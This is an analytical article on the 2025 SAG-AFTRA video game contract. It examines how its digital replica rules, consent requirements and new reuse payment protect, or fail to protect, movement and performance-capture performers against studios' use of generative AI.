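Judging by the clause numbering in the final offer, the companies also seem to have withdrawn a buyout that could have hurt the busiest movement performers. It would have let a studio pay at least six times scale to use a replica without limit in one game's dialogue or cinematics for three years. SAG-AFTRA said most performers worked fewer than about seven sessions on a game, but some movement performers worked 10, 40 or 70. If a replica did 40 days' work, the performer could have received six times scale instead of 40 times scale. A studio that needed only two days' work would have paid for two days instead of using the buyout.

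### The four gates for replicas made from other work

A studio can also build a replica from material recorded outside the IMA, such as a film performance or a podcast. The companies proposed a separate category for these, the "independently created digital replica". It had no minimum payment and, in their version, no right to suspend consent during a strike. SAG-AFTRA described four "gates" that a performer had to pass to get even these weaker rights:

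- **Experience.** The performer had to have worked under some SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years. Many movement performers could meet this condition.
- **Input.** The studio had to have made the replica mainly from voice recordings, combined voice and visual performances, or live-action work, or by prompting an AI system with the performer's name. Movement recorded without a voice did not qualify, even if the performer had recorded it under another SAG-AFTRA contract.
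- **Output.** The result had to be a vocal performance, a combined voice and visual performance in a scripted cinematic, or live action. The union understood this to exclude movement on its own.
- **Recognizability.** People had to be able to identify the performer's voice or, in live action, physical likeness. A distinctive way of moving was not enough.

The last three gates exclude movement-only performance. If a studio typed Norris's name into a generative system and asked for a silent lunge, the name would satisfy the input gate, but the lunge would fail the output gate. A studio could also use a stunt performer's fights from a film to generate combat for a game without owing anything under these terms.

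The definition also required the new performance to be one that the IMA "would have covered" if the performer had done it in person, so a company that considered movement outside the contract could exclude it on that ground too. SAG-AFTRA complained that this wording intruded on its position about coverage.

The union accepted the exclusion in part, for visual-only work recorded outside any SAG-AFTRA contract. In return, it wanted replica rights to apply whenever a company intentionally used generative AI to produce a performance identifiable as a particular person's, whatever the prompt. The final offer omitted that clause but included a promise, which both sides had already agreed on, to follow the law on any replicas the contract didn't address.

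The law firm Davis+Gilbert described the ratified version in *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025). On its reading, even a trivial ("de minimis") use of IMA material moves a replica from this weaker category into the main one. That is better for performers than the May offer, under which the category depended on what the replica was primarily made from. The firm also wrote that the weaker category covers a "vocal or visual" replica. The parties may have relaxed the requirement on a replica's output, or the phrase may just be shorthand for combined performances.

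### What a visual replica now requires

The 2025 contract kept both main limits. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's January 2026 analysis of the full text, described visual replicas as digital versions of a performer's physical likeness "used to create new scripted cinematic content". Davis+Gilbert confirmed the identifiability test and wrote that output that nobody can objectively identify as the performer "appears to be exempt". It found no clear definition of the test and expected disputes.

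When a replica does qualify, the company must get the performer's written consent in a separately signed document or clause and give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. The contract also kept the bar on collecting permission for other games at the initial hiring, with the exception for named franchises. Davis+Gilbert noted that no consent is necessary for replicas in pre-production material for a franchise the performer has already worked on. Under the final offer, the company would pay one scale fee for that use.

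By May, the two sides had agreed on the companies' formula for replicas in a released game. The performer earns at least scale for each day they would have worked, so a cinematic that would have taken three days earns at least three times scale. The company must estimate the days in good faith, using "objective criteria". The union had wanted performers to receive a list of completed shots after each session, which they could have used to check the estimate, but the companies refused.

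Performers do get a report within 90 days of the game's release. It identifies the characters for which the company used their replica and explains how it calculated the payment. The report helps only performers whose replica the company acknowledges, because the company has no replica to report for someone whose movement it thinks falls outside the definition.

The final offer also exempted alterations that are "substantially as scripted, performed, and/or recorded". A company could use a replica to lengthen a fall or change the angle of a punch and argue that the result was still substantially what the performer had done. An arbitrator with relevant expertise would decide such a dispute and could award money but not order the company to remove the material.

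### The Secondary Performance Payment

The Secondary Performance Payment for reused movement is not limited to cinematics and does not require the performer to be identifiable, so it could cover far more movement work than the replica terms do. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* listed it among the terms of the deal.

In March the companies offered 100% of scale for each session if they paid at the time, or 110% if they paid later. They could have subtracted this money from any payment due under the older integration rules. By May they had dropped the subtraction and raised the rates to 125% if they paid within 90 days of the session and 135% after that. Neither law firm gives the ratified rates, so the final offer is the best guide to them.

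Under those rates, ten reused sessions would cost the company 12.5 times scale if it paid early and 13.5 times if it waited. SAG-AFTRA valued five times scale at about $5,000 in its March chart, so the payments would be roughly $12,500 and $13,500. The performer gets this on top of the original session fees.

The higher rate for paying later gives companies little reason to pay early. A company that waits pays only for the sessions it reuses. If it reuses nine out of ten, it pays 12.15 times scale, which is still less than paying early for all ten. Paying early is cheaper only if the company reuses every session, though it might also suit a studio that cannot track which clips came from which day.

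One payment covers all later games. Under the union's March option of paying per use, ten sessions reused in one sequel would have earned 10 times scale, less than the 12.5 or 13.5 times scale the companies offered. With two sequels, the union's option would have paid 20 times scale, while the companies' offer would have stayed the same. The new payment also costs companies less than integration for any performer who earns more than scale. Integration costs 125% to 135% of the performer's total pay, so for someone on double scale it would cost twice as much as the new payment. A company that pays integration does not owe the new payment for the same excerpts.

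SAG-AFTRA intended the payment to protect movement performers from displacement by generative AI, but the wording may not achieve this. In its May counterproposal, the union specified that using a performance included "generating new Material". The final offer omitted those words and required payment when a company "uses the results and proceeds" of a performance in another game. As with integration, a studio that put only a model's output in a sequel could say that the performance itself was not in it. The union could reasonably answer that the same offer describes making a replica as using a performance's "results and proceeds", but it would not need this argument if the offer had included the wording it proposed in May.

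Two other features limit the payment. It applies only to performances recorded after the new terms took effect, so the companies' existing libraries are exempt. The union can ask for information once a year, but the companies only have to describe the payments they made in the previous twelve months, so a company that reused a performance without paying would have no payment to describe.

### Who counts as a performer?

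The new reuse payment is due only for a "covered performance". In March SAG-AFTRA predicted the companies would rarely pay it, because they already asserted movement was not covered work. The dispute about who is a performer therefore affects this payment as well as the replica terms.

The parties left that dispute open. The final offer kept the sentence reserving each side's position on coverage and stated that the contract neither expanded nor reduced the scope of covered work. The union had tentatively agreed to both sentences by 2 May, so they very probably went into the ratified contract. Neither Frankfurt Kurnit nor Davis+Gilbert reports a new definition of "performer". The union's proposed definition, which added the word "move", was already missing from its May counterproposal.

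This was a compromise. The companies did not get the union to accept that movement could fall outside the contract, and the union kept its position that performance capture is covered work. If a studio hires someone to record a library of falls and refuses to use union terms, the union can still bring a claim. An arbitrator would presumably have to interpret the old phrase "in any other manner perform". Claims were already pending under the old contract, and in May the union insisted that negotiations over the new payment not affect them.

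### The zombie soldier under the final terms

If a studio trains a model on Norris's zombie recordings and uses it to generate new attacks during play, the replica terms do not apply, because the attacks are not scripted cinematic content. The studio does not need her consent and owes her no replica fee, even if every colleague would recognize the movement as hers.

She would have a better chance if the model generated a cinematic in which the zombie soldier crosses a ruined street. She would still have to show that the movement was objectively identifiable as hers, which might be possible if she alone had played a distinctive zombie but hard if she had been one of forty in a horde. If the studio had trained the model on several performers, she would also have to show that the movement came primarily from her work. If she succeeded, the studio would need her signed consent, and a scene that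 would have taken two days to capture would earn her at least twice scale.

If the studio instead reuses her original recordings in a sequel, she does not have to be recognizable. Four reused sessions would earn her 5 or 5.4 times scale at the rates in the final offer, if the studio accepts that the sessions were covered performance.

She would still have no claim if a studio prompted a general motion model for a lunging zombie. The union might never learn that the studio had used one, because the union's May counterproposal no longer included its request for a list of AI-generated characters.

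California's AB 2602 adds little for her. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025), the law can void a contract clause permitting a digital replica only if three conditions are met: the replica replaces work the performer would otherwise have done, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the use, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. Someone working under the IMA has a union, so the third condition isn't met. The law might help a movement performer whom a studio hired outside the contract, but they would still have to show that a creature's movement was a digital replica of them.

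### How the two sides described the deal

Audrey Cooling, speaking for the companies, said the contract delivered "industry-leading AI protections", according to Comics Beat's *Video game industry actors pass SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. That claim is hard to accept for movement, since the union's contract for independent games defined replicas without an identifiability test. SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, was more restrained, calling the result "important progress" in LAist's *Video game performers sign new contract*.

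The 95.04% vote for ratification shows broad support for the whole package, but it does not separate movement performers from voice actors, who gained more from the AI terms. Members were also voting on pay. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025) reported an immediate rise of 15.17%, followed by 3% in each of three years. The first figure equals the 7% and 7.64% rises in the companies' 2024 offer, compounded, so the year on strike did not increase that part of the deal.

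Elmaleh discussed the outcome on podcasts that summer, including Game Developer's *Digging into SAG-AFTRA’s Stellar Win With Sarah Elmaleh* (2025). Esports Legal News' *SAG-AFTRA Win Against AI in Gaming* (2025) reports that the most contentious issue was what she called "strike suspension language", the rules on whether a company can keep generating material from a performer's replica while that performer is on strike.

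The drafts support that account. By early May the union had accepted the identifiability test and agreed to leave coverage open, but it was still fighting a requirement that performers repay money before suspending consent. The companies' final offer appears to have replaced repayment with a right to finish material they had already paid for. Performers won the power to suspend consent during a strike, although Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech Technology* (2025) noted an exception for replicas already built into a game to generate speech as it runs. A movement performer can use this power only if the studio's model counts as a replica under the contract, and it does not count when it generates movement during play.
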